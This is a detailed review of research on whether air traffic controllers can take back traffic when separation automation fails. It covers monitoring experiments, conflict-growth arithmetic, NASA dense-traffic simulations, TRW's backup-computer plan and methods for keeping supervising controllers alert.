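Knowing less about the traffic matters most if it delays action. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America measured that delay in 2001. Certified controllers either separated simulated traffic themselves or watched it and clicked a button when they saw a potential conflict. A summary of the experiment, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), lists 14 controllers, but the original abstract lists 18. The traffic averaged 11 aircraft in one condition and 17 in the other.

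Overall, controllers flagged conflicts 251 seconds in advance when controlling and 197 seconds in advance when monitoring. Nearly all of the difference came from the busier traffic, where they flagged conflicts almost two minutes later when monitoring. With 11 aircraft, monitoring did not delay detection. An airliner flies about 16 nautical miles in two minutes, so the delay in busier traffic would use up much of the room for a gentle turn or an early level-off.

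Monitoring had no significant effect on how many conflicts the controllers missed. In either role, they missed about 15% in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. Those rates are high for professionals, probably in part because the aircraft flew free-flight routes through airspace without the usual structure, which few of the controllers would have been used to. With practice, they might have missed fewer conflicts and become quicker at monitoring.

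The controllers also remembered only 17% of altitudes after controlling and 6% after monitoring, a marginally significant difference. This poor recall may be less of a concern than it seems, because earlier research reviewed by Willems and Truitt found that controllers are poor at recalling exact altitudes but good at recalling relations, such as which of two aircraft is higher. A controller can use that knowledge to separate two aircraft and read the exact altitudes off the screen.

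In the 2001 experiment, pilots were responsible for keeping their own aircraft separated, so there was no software to fail. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. This is direct evidence that professionals can come to rely on a tool, but it concerns a single conflict, and the controllers had lost only a warning, not software that chose clearances for them.

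Controllers may also have trouble when traffic is light. In *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, Claudatos (2018) reanalysed a simulation in which eight retired controllers worked with and without software that took over routine tasks. Traffic was either at then-current levels or 20% higher. The controllers were slowest to detect conflicts when traffic was lighter and they had the software. As traffic rose, their detection got significantly worse without the software but did not decline significantly with it.

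Claudatos suggests that the controllers had too little to do. If so, the quiet night traffic that Maastricht wants to automate first could be the easiest for controllers to take back, but they could also be most likely to stop watching it. Eight people are too few to settle this. They were also still responsible for finding conflicts themselves, and an alarm would remove much of the problem.

### Which kinds of automation do the most harm

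Software can take over different parts of a controller's work, which researchers often divide into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the example of the climbing aircraft, a program could highlight the two aircraft, predict that they will meet, select the level-off at 34,000 feet, or send the clearance.

Sethumadhavan (2009), in *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance*, compared four groups whose software helped with different stages of the task. When the software became unreliable, the group whose software had only helped gather information detected an upcoming collision significantly sooner than each of the other three. Lower situation awareness statistically accounted for the other groups' delay. A Texas Tech University thesis, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller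 Situation Awareness*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. It reports 72 participants and attributes the delay particularly to poorer awareness of altitude and destination.

A controller needs those two facts to project where an aircraft will go. A controller who knows that the eastbound aircraft has to leave the sector at 37,000 feet will expect it to climb and will check what is above it, but one who has forgotten its destination may see only a level aircraft with nothing near it.

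The result also suggests that some of the harm begins well below level 4, because the conflict-detection tools that controllers already use belong to the second stage, which was among the slower three. But every participant had some automation, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse controllers did with each type than they would have done working by hand throughout.

The same pattern appears outside air traffic control. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues used 18 experiments to examine whether performance rises or falls as automation does more. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if the measure always rises as automation increases, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no relation.

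| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help until it failed and to hurt afterwards. Of the nine experiments on manual performance after a failure, five found worse performance with more automation, three found practically no relation, and one found better performance. The correlations measure how consistent the order was, not the size of the loss, so a value of −0.34 could come from people who were a second slower or a minute slower.

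Onnasch and colleagues found a much stronger relation, −0.90, in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Designers could respond by letting software do any amount of analysis but leaving the choice of action to a person. The National Research Council's panel drew the line at about the same point for risky clearances. However, only two of the six experiments behind the −0.90 figure measured manual performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Leaving the choice to a person is a plausible boundary, and it fits the idea that choosing a clearance keeps a controller informed, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figure suggests.

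Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and students took part in all but four. The only one with working air traffic controllers was the 2005 experiment with the conflict aid. Onnasch and colleagues scored it as showing no relation between the amount of automation and any of their measures.

Jamieson and Skraaning object to the whole approach. In a reply to David Kaber, who took part in several of the experiments, they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would prefer to study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what happens there. A control room is certainly closer to such a setting than a student with a single screen. Their objection is a good reason to distrust any precise forecast from the meta-analysis, but not a reason to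 expect that controllers would recover better than the students did. The two FAA experiments found lower awareness in professionals too.

### Running the sector after the automation stops

Very few researchers have had people continue controlling traffic after the automation stops. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005), participants alternated between automated help and manual control during the trials. They performed significantly better in the manual periods if the software had just been gathering or analysing information than if it had been making decisions or carrying them out.

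This agrees with the supposed boundary at choosing an action, but only partly with Sethumadhavan, who found that automated analysis already slowed people down. The two experiments may have tested different things. Sethumadhavan measured how soon people noticed a single impending collision while relying on faulty software. Perry and colleagues measured how well people handled traffic after the software was no longer in use. Their switches were built into the trial, so they resemble an orderly handover more than a software crash.

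An experiment at Delft University of Technology came closest to testing a full takeover. In *Gamification* (Badea, 2021), 16 students and staff, one of whom had some training as a controller, supervised software that separated all the traffic in a simplified version of one of Maastricht's sectors. The sector held about 11 aircraft at a time. After 67 minutes, an alert announced that the automation had failed. The participants dismissed the alert and controlled the same aircraft by hand for nearly 12 minutes.

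While the software was running, it made seven staged mistakes, such as sending an aircraft to the wrong exit or too close to restricted airspace, and every participant found all seven. After the software failed, two of the 16 participants each let a pair of aircraft get closer than 5 nautical miles, both about nine minutes into manual control. One had been concentrating on another part of the screen, and the other had wrongly predicted that the aircraft would pass safely.

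Participants who were excellent at noticing faults could still lose separation when they had to run the sector. The first minute or two after they took over may have been less dangerous than one might expect, because the software had kept aircraft 7 miles apart and the participants probably inherited fairly orderly traffic. Nine minutes later, many of the aircraft would have been where the participants had sent them.

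Half of the participants had also steered a few fictional aircraft during the supervision phase to keep them busy. Both losses of separation happened in this group, but the fictional aircraft had disappeared when the automation failed, and Badea sees no basis for a link. The group that had only watched gave more instructions on average just after the failure, and two of its members gave far more than anyone else. Badea thinks they may have been reacting to a long period with nothing to do. An extra instruction took a few mouse clicks in the experiment, but over a voice radio it could delay a more urgent one.

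Two losses of separation in about three hours of combined manual control would be a terrible record for a real control centre. Badea's experiment cannot show whether monitoring caused them, because it had no group that controlled the traffic by hand from the start. Students might have made the same mistakes after an hour of practice even if they had not been monitoring beforehand.

Later work has not filled this gap. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder, also at Delft, reported that asking participants questions during supervision reduced the peak in workload after a failure, but the study had only eight participants. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) at the University of Western Australia again studied whether people detect automation failures.

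The next table shows how unevenly researchers have covered the three abilities.

| Experiment | Participants | Noticing a problem | Resolving the next conflict | Running the sector afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willems and Truitt | 16 professionals | Awareness of traffic only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001 | 14 or 18 professionals | Tested | Only by people already in control | Not tested |
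| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Professionals | Tested, with an imperfect aid | No result after a takeover | No result after a takeover |
| Sethumadhavan | 72 people | Tested | No result reported | No result reported |
| Perry and colleagues | Number not given | Not the main question | Not separated from overall performance | Tested after planned switches |
| Badea | 16 students and staff | Tested | Only heading efficiency in the first two minutes | Tested for 12 minutes, without a comparison group |

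The largest gap in the research is that nobody seems to have measured how long professional controllers need to give a first clearance that works after software has been separating their traffic. The National Research Council's panel needed that figure to compare with the time available. The two-minute delay from 2001 in seeing a conflict is part of that time, but the controller must also choose a clearance and get a pilot to follow it.

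### Which way the methods bias the results

All of these experiments differ from a real failure in some ways that make monitoring look less harmful than it would be. The most serious difference is probably that participants know something will go wrong. Participants in Badea's experiment saw a fault about every ten minutes, and most said afterwards that expecting faults had helped them stay alert. A supervisor at Maastricht might go years without a failure. Laboratory detection rates are therefore likely to be too high, and reaction times too short.

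Short sessions can also lead experiments to understate the effects of monitoring. Willems and Truitt cite research in which vigilance usually declined only after a considerable time, such as two hours, although some studies found an earlier decline. Their own runs lasted half an hour. Controllers' basic eye movements did not change, and Willems and Truitt thought the experiment may have been too brief to alter such well-practised habits. A session of an hour or two also cannot show what happens to a skill that someone hardly uses for a year. All the professionals in these experiments were current or former controllers who had separated aircraft as part of their job.

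However, those professionals were new to monitoring. Supervisors trained for the job might learn where to look and what to remember. They would presumably also have displays designed to keep them informed, whereas the FAA's participants had vague instructions and ordinary equipment. In these respects, the experiments probably overstate the loss.

Experiments on students understate how well controllers would perform in a control room, but it is harder to predict how using students affects the measured drop in performance after monitoring. Students have less skill to lose, so an hour of watching may affect them little. But experienced controllers recognise familiar traffic patterns and may be able to rebuild their mental picture of the traffic much faster.

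A clearer effect of the small numbers is that they hide differences. Badea's groups had eight people each, so the effects of the monitoring styles would have had to differ greatly to stand out from the variation between individuals. An experiment this small can find no significant difference even when there is one that matters for safety.

Simplifying the traffic can make the controllers' task easier or harder. Badea kept every aircraft at the same level and allowed only changes of heading. That removed climbs and descents, which are hard to predict, but it also ruled out the simple solution of putting aircraft at different levels. Participants gave instructions with a mouse, so nobody misheard a clearance or had to wait for a free moment on the frequency. The FAA's fictional sector made the task harder, because its controllers had known it for about a day and lacked years of experience with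 its routes. That unfamiliarity will be realistic if European controllers do come to cover wider areas that they know less well.

Traffic density may matter more than any of these. In both the 1999 and the 2001 experiments, monitoring did no measurable harm in lighter traffic and considerable harm in busier traffic. Yet the busier traffic was still manageable. Controllers in the FAA experiment rated their workload at only about 6 out of 10 when controlling the heavier traffic, and the 17 aircraft in the 2001 experiment are at the top of the normal range for one American sector. If the delay keeps growing with the number of aircraft, it would be longer in a sector with 30 than in these experiments.

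The National Research Council recommended in 1998 that researchers model recovery in dense traffic for particular designs and procedures. NASA has since simulated sectors with traffic that dense, but mostly while the software was running.

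## How much traffic people could take back

When separation software fails, traffic must be reduced to what controllers can handle without it, which is called their manual capacity. This capacity depends on how much time the work takes. Controllers have to check regularly that every aircraft is where it should be. Most aircraft also need instructions, and only one person can speak on a radio frequency at a time. Conflicts take the longest, because the controller has to spot each one, choose a clearance that does not cause another, and watch the aircraft carry it out.

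Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, call the workload of separating aircraft the main limit on en route capacity. This is why each American sector has a maximum number of aircraft, the Monitor Alert Parameter. The FAA's published rule for setting it is short:

Maximum aircraft = average time in the sector, in seconds ÷ 36, up to a limit of 18

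The rule effectively allows each aircraft 36 seconds of the controller's time over the whole crossing. If aircraft take 9 minutes, or 540 seconds, to cross a sector, the maximum is 15 aircraft. The maximum reaches 18 at 11 minutes and stops rising, however large the sector.

This is a planning limit, and a nineteenth aircraft would not make a controller suddenly fail. The rule doesn't account for conflicts between aircraft, so two sectors with the same maximum can differ greatly in how hard they are to control. It also assumes that the controller already knows the traffic.

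### Why conflicts grow faster than traffic

A sector with 15 aircraft has 105 pairs that could conflict (15 × 14 ÷ 2), and a sector with 30 has 435. If the aircraft cross at random, each pair is about equally likely to conflict, so doubling the traffic produces about four times as many conflicts.

*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) traces this rule to a formula Robert Machol published in 1979. Georges Maignan used it in 1992 to conclude that three times the traffic would bring nine times the conflicts. Later work by Jardin supported the rule for traffic on structured routes too.

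*A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) reports aircraft and conflict counts from a NASA simulation of four sectors at two traffic levels. The counts give a rough check on whether conflicts grow with the square of traffic. The busier level had 35% more aircraft on average, which would mean 82% more conflicts if they did. The actual increase was 64% when controllers had no arrival schedule to meet and 75% when they had one. Conflicts therefore grew much faster than traffic, though somewhat more slowly than its square.

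How much traffic people could take back depends on more than the number of aircraft. One of the four sectors was small and had airliners climbing and descending through level traffic. It had the second-lowest aircraft count but needed the most conflict resolutions, including 55% of the urgent ones.

Storms can have a similar effect by squeezing traffic into less space. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) describes a simulated storm that covered about 20% of a sector but made about half of it unusable. If the same aircraft must fit into half the space, each pair is roughly twice as likely to conflict.

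Suppose, for illustration, that each aircraft needs 30 seconds of a controller's routine work during a 12-minute crossing, and each conflict takes a minute to resolve. With 15 aircraft and 6 conflicts an hour, routine work takes about 63% of the controller's time and conflicts take 10%. With 30 aircraft and 24 conflicts an hour, the figures are 125% and 40%, far more work than the controller has time to do. Even if a working data link halved the routine work, the total would be slightly over 100%.

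### Emptying one sector

A controller who takes over 30 aircraft has to handle all of them only until some leave the sector. In this illustrative example, a controller can handle 15 aircraft manually, the automated system handles 30, and each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector. When the software stops, the aircraft already inside leave at an even rate of 2.5 a minute.

If no more aircraft enter the sector, 15 remain after 6 minutes. If the neighbouring sectors need 5 minutes to stop sending traffic, the sector stays full for those 5 minutes and then takes another 6 to drop to 15 aircraft, for a total of 11 minutes.

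If 15 aircraft produce 6 conflicts an hour, 30 produce 24 an hour, or 0.4 a minute, because conflicts rise with the square of the number of aircraft. As the sector empties from 30 aircraft to 15 over 6 minutes, the rate falls to 0.1 a minute, which gives about 1.4 conflicts in that time. Five minutes at the full load add another 2.

| | Inflow stops at once | Neighbours need 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
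| Time until 15 aircraft remain | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Conflicts expected by then | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance of having none, if they arise independently | 25% | 3% |

Almost half of the 1.4 conflicts occur in the first two minutes, when the sector is fullest. The controller is also least ready then, because a takeover begins with working out what has failed.

Stopping the inflow quickly helps more than a moderate increase in manual capacity. Suppose a long spell of monitoring has left the controller able to handle only 10 aircraft instead of 15. If inflow stops at once, traffic takes 8 minutes instead of 6 to fall to a number the controller can handle, but the expected number of conflicts rises only from 1.4 to 1.5 because traffic is already thin during the extra two minutes. A five-minute delay in stopping inflow more than doubles the expected number of conflicts.

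These figures don't account for the software's last clearances, which would already have removed many of the conflicts. Suppose those clearances keep all aircraft, including those about to enter the sector, clear of each other for the next 8 minutes. If inflow stops at once, the sector falls to 15 aircraft before any conflict can occur. If neighbouring sectors need 5 minutes to stop the inflow, conflicts can occur only in the last 3 of the 11 minutes, and the expected number falls from 3.4 to about 0.5.

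Eight minutes is realistic for some designs. In NASA's 2012 simulation of the Cleveland sectors, which Cabrall and colleagues also described, the software could predict conflicts further ahead but typically started resolving them only about 8 minutes beforehand. Mercer, Homola and colleagues also report in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments* that it usually looked for paths at least 5.9 nautical miles apart. That is 0.9 miles more than the required 5, a distance an airliner at cruising speed covers in about 7 seconds. Small timing errors could therefore bring some of the conflicts back.

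Some aircraft would have no complete plan. In the 2010 simulations, when TSAFE, the short-range program in NASA's design, turned an aircraft away from an urgent conflict, it gave only a heading, and the controller had to work out a path back to the original route. If the software failed just after such a turn, the aircraft would stay on that heading until somebody noticed, perhaps flying into traffic that the original plan had avoided.

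### When many sectors fail together

The sector in the example empties because neighbouring sectors can accept its aircraft. If those sectors have lost the same software, each aircraft passes from one overloaded controller to another. Stopping traffic from entering the affected area helps only at its edge, and stopping departures does nothing about aircraft already in the air.

Suppose, again for illustration, that ten sectors fail together, each with 30 aircraft, and that aircraft need an hour to cross the whole area. If no more aircraft enter and those inside leave at a steady rate, traffic takes 30 minutes to fall by half instead of 6. The expected number of conflicts in that time is about 7 per sector, or 70 across the area. In a failure across a whole country, aircraft would leave the system mainly by landing, and airports can accept only a limited number an hour.

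The software's last plan would also help less, because a plan that keeps aircraft apart for 8 minutes covers all 6 minutes needed to empty a single sector but only about a quarter of those 30 minutes. AERA's planners dealt with this by having aircraft that could not safely leave hold where they were.

Staffing sets a separate limit. If each controller supervises 60 aircraft but can control only 15 manually, ten controllers supervising 600 aircraft could take back 150, a quarter of the traffic. Keeping all 600 moving would take 40 controllers, enough workstations and radio frequencies for them, and smaller sectors.

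A short failure might not require so many controllers, because managers could hold departures until the software returned. During a long one, the centre would have to run at a quarter of its normal traffic or find more controllers who could work manually. If planners use automation to reduce the number of controllers, less traffic can therefore continue after a failure, even if the remaining controllers are as skilled as before.

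### NASA's simulations of dense traffic

NASA's Ames Research Center tested controllers and automation at these densities in a series of simulations between 2007 and 2012. The first, in 2007, best indicates what happens when people resolve conflicts themselves. It compared three ways of resolving conflicts in 30-minute runs at one, two and three times current traffic. A participant worked alone, worked with a program that suggested solutions on request, or left everything to the program.

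Nine people took part, including retired controllers, and each was responsible for several sectors at once. The sectors held about 30 aircraft at the lowest traffic level, 60 at the next and 90 at the highest. The table shows the average number of times per run that two aircraft came too close.

| Who resolved the conflicts | Current traffic | Twice current traffic | Three times current traffic |
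|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.06 | 1.81 | 28.19 |
| Person with suggestions from the program | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Program alone | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

At three times current traffic, people working without the program lost separation almost once a minute. They rated their peak workload at 6.94 out of 7. Participants gave up four times during these runs, as Homola had told them they could. One retired controller gave up both times, so Homola left that person's results out of the averages.

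Even these figures overstate what a controller could do after a total failure of the separation software. Participants who worked "alone" still had a display that warned them of every conflict without error, and Homola told them to trust it completely. They sent clearances by data link and only had to resolve conflicts. That helps explain how one person could manage about 30 aircraft at current traffic levels, well above the normal maximum for a sector. The participants also worked the traffic themselves from the start of each run.

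Comparing the first two rows gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of a smaller failure, in which controllers lose only the program that suggests solutions. Without that program, safety was no different at current traffic, but losses of separation roughly tripled at twice current traffic and rose almost sevenfold at three times.

The results also allow a very rough estimate for the worked example. The runs at twice current traffic had about 32 conflicts each, and people working alone failed to prevent roughly 6% of them. If a controller did as well with the 3.4 conflicts in the slower case, about one automation failure in five would lead to a loss of separation. The software's last plan could lower that proportion, and a collision would be far less likely than a loss of separation. But a real controller would not have perfect alerts if the whole program had stopped, and might notice conflicts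 later after a period of monitoring.

#### Difficult cases and longer runs

In 2008, NASA staged abnormal events at two and three times the traffic of the time. According to Homola and colleagues, the software that dealt with conflicts well in advance resolved 98% of them. Controllers handled scripted abnormal events and urgent conflicts, sometimes with TSAFE's help, and only 75% of the urgent conflicts were resolved. A controller who has just taken over a full sector may also face several urgent conflicts, but the controllers in this study handled individual problems while the software managed the rest of the traffic.

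Two sets of runs followed in 2010. In the first, ten current and recently retired controllers rotated through 30-minute runs at about 1.5 and 2 times current traffic. The software resolved most conflicts by itself and passed the rest to the controller. Together they resolved more than 99% of the conflicts, but 20 losses of separation occurred, 18 of them at the higher traffic level.

The participants also rated the operation safe less often as traffic rose, 91% of the time at 1.5 times current traffic but only 68% at twice current traffic. Their average workload stayed below 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 6, so a controller can have little to do and still think the operation unsafe. The participants' comments suggest that they worried less about the number of aircraft than about how many conflicts occurred at once and how few clear paths there were for resolving them.

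Each run in the second set lasted three hours, long enough for shift changes, boredom and fatigue to matter. Twelve current and retired controllers took turns at eight sectors over four afternoons, working one-hour shifts with a break in between. The normal maximum for these sectors was 18 aircraft, but one sector reached 62. There were 42 losses of separation, compared with the 1,450 that the traffic would have produced if nobody had intervened.

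Prevot and colleagues blame most of these on the automation. In 64% of cases, the software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all. Controller error contributed to 12%. About 24% involved an aircraft that had left its planned path to avoid one conflict and then encountered another. The same weakness would trouble a controller if the software failed just after such a turn.

Handing traffic from one person to another may have added some risk. The first 10 and last 3 minutes of a controller's shift made up about 22% of the shift but accounted for 31% of the losses. With only 42 losses in all, the difference could be chance. An unplanned takeover would be much harder, because in these handovers the outgoing controllers had briefed their replacements and the software was still running.

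Workload depended more on storms and arrival schedules than on the number of aircraft. One participant called the quiet periods "dull and boring", while in about a quarter of the ratings after the third hour, participants judged the operation uncontrollable. The quiet periods are more worrying for a takeover than the busy ones, because a supervisor can feel comfortable with 40 or 50 aircraft on the screen but would have to handle all of them at once if the automation failed.

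#### Trouble at one and a half times current traffic

The 2012 simulation moved from almost manual control to almost full automation in four stages. Traffic rose at each stage, from a sector maximum of 18 aircraft to 22, 27 and finally 36. In the third stage, half the aircraft had data link and a program suggested solutions on request, but controllers were still responsible for finding and resolving conflicts. In the fourth, the software did most of this.

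The software detected 2,323 conflicts over the four stages, and 25 led to a loss of separation. The third stage had 1.5 times current traffic and accounted for 60% of the losses. The fourth had twice current traffic but no more losses than the first. Controllers reported their lowest workload and highest awareness in the fourth stage, but they judged the operation unsafe in 40% of their ratings of the third.

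Mercer and colleagues suspect that controllers in the third stage created further conflicts with their own clearances. That stage had about as many conflicts as the much busier fourth, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may also have helped in the fourth, but practice cannot easily explain why the third went worse than the first two.

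Suppose the automation in the fourth stage partly failed, so that it could still detect conflicts and suggest solutions but could no longer act. The controllers would be doing roughly the job they had in the third stage, with a third more aircraft. They were already struggling with the lower level of traffic, so they probably couldn't handle the higher level, even with the automation's advice.

NASA apparently never tested that switch, or a total stop, in these simulations. The experiments show that automation can manage two or three times current traffic with few losses of separation, and that people resolving conflicts themselves begin to fail between one and two times current traffic.

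### The spare computers in TRW's plan

In the 1970s, the engineering company TRW carried out a study for the US government on how far to automate air traffic control. The study had already avoided relying on people to take over when automation failed. Mertes and Jenney (1974) summarized it in *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System*. A companion volume, published by the Department of Transportation, sets out what the system would need when parts of it failed.

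TRW planned two regional centres, each with 100 en route sectors in ten divisions. Each centre would have 1,000 small processing modules and 10 spares. If a module failed, the system would first search for unused capacity in that module or a neighbouring one. It could also stop less important tasks, borrow capacity from the other centre or switch to a spare.

A person could take over a failed task only if it suited a human, took no more than 10 seconds, and came up no more than twice per flight or 40 times an hour at a facility. Of 126 possible failures that TRW examined, it chose manual backup for only two, which involved preparing operational reports and receiving requests for flight-planning information. It did not use manual backup for any of the tasks involved in tracking and separating aircraft.

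For example, one of those tasks was predicting each aircraft's future position, which the computer would do about 240 times per flight. TRW estimated that a person would need 10 seconds for one part of each prediction, or 40 minutes per flight for that part alone. Controllers do not work this way, since they can often see at a glance that two aircraft will stay well apart. TRW was asking whether a person could do the computer's job, which is harder than keeping fewer aircraft apart by other means.

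TRW based its staffing on the manual work needed in normal operations and relied almost entirely on spare computing capacity to handle failures. The table shows how a regional centre would respond as more of the modules that tracked and separated aircraft failed.

| Modules lost | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Use the centre's own spares |
| 11 to 20 | Use the spares of both regional centres |
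| 21 to 29 | Also use the spares of the national centre |
| 100, enough for ten sectors | Use all of these and stop long-range conflict prediction in 70 of the centre's 100 sectors |

In the last case, TRW expected the 70 sectors to lose some capacity or efficiency but no safety, because other functions would still detect conflicts at shorter range. A large failure at an airport's control facility would close it while the regional centre rerouted the traffic. Complete sets of backup computers for all these facilities would have avoided that but increased the number of machines in the whole system by almost 32%.

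Sharing computers in this way would greatly reduce how often controllers had to take over after an ordinary hardware fault. It would help less with a software error, which can stop the spare too, as at Swanwick in 2014. TRW assumed that one module's failure would not cause others to fail, and left human error and broken communication links out of the analysis. It also did not regard the failure of a whole regional centre as credible, so it made no plan for handling the aircraft if 100 sectors lost their computers at once.

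## Keeping controllers attentive while automation works

TRW's plan avoided relying on people after a failure. SESAR JU's level 4 still has a person supervising the software, so designers need a way to keep that person ready to act.

Telling controllers to concentrate will not be enough. Kim, in *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition* (2019), cites research suggesting that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Other estimates of this limit range from ten minutes to about two hours.

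Researchers have tried handing work back to people supervising the automation when their attention drops, asking them questions about the traffic, and leaving them some aircraft to control. Each method is useful for a takeover only if it helps people control traffic better after the automation fails.

### Adapting the automation to the controller

MINIMA, a SESAR project that finished in 2018, built automation that gave controllers more to do when they became less alert. Its designers treated falling vigilance as an early sign that a controller was going out of the loop. *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test on simulated traffic around a busy airport. Software planned the arrivals' paths and sent the instructions, but it guaranteed separation between arrivals only where their routes merged, so controllers had to deal with the few conflicts elsewhere.

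Electrodes on the scalp recorded each controller's brain activity. To calibrate the system, the researchers had the controller monitor traffic for 15 minutes and asked two questions in the first five minutes so that the controller would start alert. A program used these recordings to learn how that controller's brain activity differed between high and low vigilance. In an earlier trial with five controllers, it distinguished the beginning of a monitoring run from the end with about 82% accuracy.

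Brain activity is an indirect measure of readiness. It may change during a run because the person is getting tired or has settled into the task, and an alert controller may still not know where a particular aircraft is going.

During the test, the program calculated a vigilance score every 30 seconds and used the scores to classify the controller's vigilance every five minutes:

- If vigilance had mostly been low and automation was high, the system reduced the automation. Controllers got some traffic to manage by hand, or extra information such as which aircraft they had not been monitoring and which might lose separation.
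- If vigilance was high, the system returned to the higher level of automation.

If a controller's attention dropped just after a check, the system could take almost five minutes to react. If the software crashed during that time, the controller would be no better prepared than without the system.

Fifteen Italian controllers took part in November 2017, and the researchers analysed the results of 13. Each controller worked two 45-minute runs in random order, one with constant high automation and one with the adaptive system. Each run had about 100 aircraft.

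The adaptive system improved attention. Measured vigilance was higher, and controllers spent less time in a low-vigilance state. They also looked at new aircraft sooner, taking about four minutes on average when their vigilance was high, compared with about six under constant automation. Questionnaires about workload and mind-wandering showed no significant differences.

However, the adaptive system did not improve separation. The table shows the average share of time when all the aircraft under the controller's responsibility were far enough apart.

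| Controller's vigilance | Constant high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89% | 91% |
| High | 97% | 82% |

Alert controllers using the adaptive system had the worst result, although this was the combination MINIMA was trying to produce. Overall, constant automation did better than adaptive automation, by a margin at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). Controllers may have been most alert when they had just received traffic to handle by hand, which would also have given them more chances to make mistakes.

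Berberian and colleagues think readers should probably disregard these figures. Some controllers thought aircraft were ignoring their instructions and may have stopped giving them. The aircraft had obeyed, but the researchers could not tell how much the misunderstanding had affected the results. They had also staged only one loss of separation per run, because frequent conflicts would have kept controllers alert and defeated the purpose of the experiment.

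MINIMA's experiment supports the claim that handing work back to controllers made them more vigilant while the automation was still running. It did not test a takeover, because the researchers never switched off the automation and nobody had to control the whole area without it. The project's summary for the European Commission, CORDIS's *MItigating Negative Impacts of Monitoring high levels of Automation*, therefore claims more than the experiment showed when it describes the system as "fully addressing the risks" of giving people a monitoring role.

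The method would also be harder to use in dense traffic. CORDIS acknowledges that reducing the automation can reduce the system's performance. If planners have filled a sector to the limit of what the software can handle, there may be little work it can safely give to a controller.

Later SESAR projects, including CODA, have continued to work on assistants that adapt to the controller's mental state. To test whether such an assistant prepares controllers for a failure, researchers would have to stop the automation without warning, with and without the assistant, and compare how well controllers then separated the traffic.

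### Asking the supervisor questions

Researchers often measure situation awareness by asking people questions about the traffic. Kim and colleagues at Delft used such questions to help people maintain situation awareness. A window beside the radar screen showed a yes-or-no question roughly every 100 seconds. Participants had 30 seconds to answer, and the window kept count of their right and wrong answers.

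The lower-level questions were about perception and comprehension, for example whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. The higher-level questions were about comprehension and projection, for example whether a conflict between two aircraft would become critical in a given number of minutes. To answer that, participants had to work out where both aircraft were going, as a controller would have to in a takeover.

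The eight participants were staff and students who had taken part in similar experiments, and none was a professional controller. They supervised software that was separating about 12 aircraft, all at 29,000 feet, and had been told that it could fail. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded and the questions stopped. The participants then controlled the traffic by hand for four minutes, using the mouse to change headings and speeds. The simulation ran at twice normal speed, and the scenario included four conflicts after the failure.

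Unlike MINIMA, this experiment tested a takeover. Everyone's workload jumped when the automation failed, but participants rated it significantly lower about a minute later if they had been answering higher-level questions. The jump was smallest when they had answered such questions throughout the longer period of supervision.

Participants' control of the traffic did not measurably improve. Nobody lost separation after either kind of question, and the kind of question made no significant difference to how close aircraft came to each other, how much of the time the conflict alarm was on, or how many instructions participants gave.

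Nobody lost separation, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference in safety. With only eight participants, the researchers could also easily have missed a small effect. A lower workload in the first minute might still help a controller who had to handle more aircraft, at different levels, and give instructions by voice, but Kim and colleagues would need a harder test to show that.

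The experiment also had no runs without questions, so it cannot show whether higher-level or lower-level questions are better than asking supervisors nothing. Some participants found the higher-level questions unclear and guessed, so their scores were a poor measure of how well they understood the traffic.

Kim and colleagues doubt that the tool would work well in a control room. They found it distracting, and it did not explain what the automation was doing or let people practise controlling traffic. After an early failure, participants found the questions more useful but also more annoying, probably because they were hard to answer while watching the software. A question every 100 seconds is 36 an hour, and a supervisor who had not seen a failure in years might start answering without much thought.

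The researchers think the tool is more promising for training, where software could demonstrate how to control the traffic while the questions direct trainees' attention to what matters. In a control room, fewer and more specific questions might work better, such as which two aircraft would need an instruction first if the software stopped now.

### Leaving the controller some of the aircraft

Controllers would need artificial tasks less if they still had real aircraft to control. Researchers at Delft and Maastricht have studied a system in which software fully controls some flights and a person controls the others in the same airspace. Maastricht plans a similar division for ARGOS, with the software controlling the simpler flights.

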